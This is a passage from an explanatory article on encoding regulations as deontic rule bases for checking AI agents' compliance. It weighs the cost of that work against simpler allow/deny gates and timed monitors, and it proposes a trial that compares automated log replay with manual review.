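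At the pilot's rate, encoding a regulation of 1,000 paragraphs would take one specialist roughly 20 weeks, if the other chapters are as dense as the one on complaints and the specialist can't reuse much. That is a lot of work for one company with 70,000 customers. But every operator in Australia has to file a yearly statement of compliance with the same code, so a single encoding could serve them all if the regulator accepted it. A company that encodes its private export policy can't share the work in this way. Companies could share an encoding of the breach-reporting law that Australia plans for 2027, because all those running AI agents under it would need the same deadlines and exceptions.

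If an agent has only bans, and every route to the forbidden act passes through a gate, an allow/deny engine is enough. If a breach creates one or two duties with deadlines, timed monitors and a few lines of ordinary code will do, provided that somebody tests them on traces that contain a violation. A deontic rule base starts to pay when several of these conditions hold together:

- Different departments or authorities write the rules, and exceptions accumulate.
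- Some rules depend on whether another rule permits an act or has been broken.
- The rules change often, and the company must be able to show which version applied.
- The agents belong to several owners, so that no single gate controls them all.
- Somebody outside the company, such as a regulator or a customer, will examine the reasoning.

A company that isn't sure can run its own comparison on one policy, which would take a few weeks. One team encodes the policy and replays three months of logs, while a second team reviews the same logs by hand. The company then compares the hours each team spent and the genuine breaches each found, including any that only one team caught. Governatori and colleagues didn't run this comparison.
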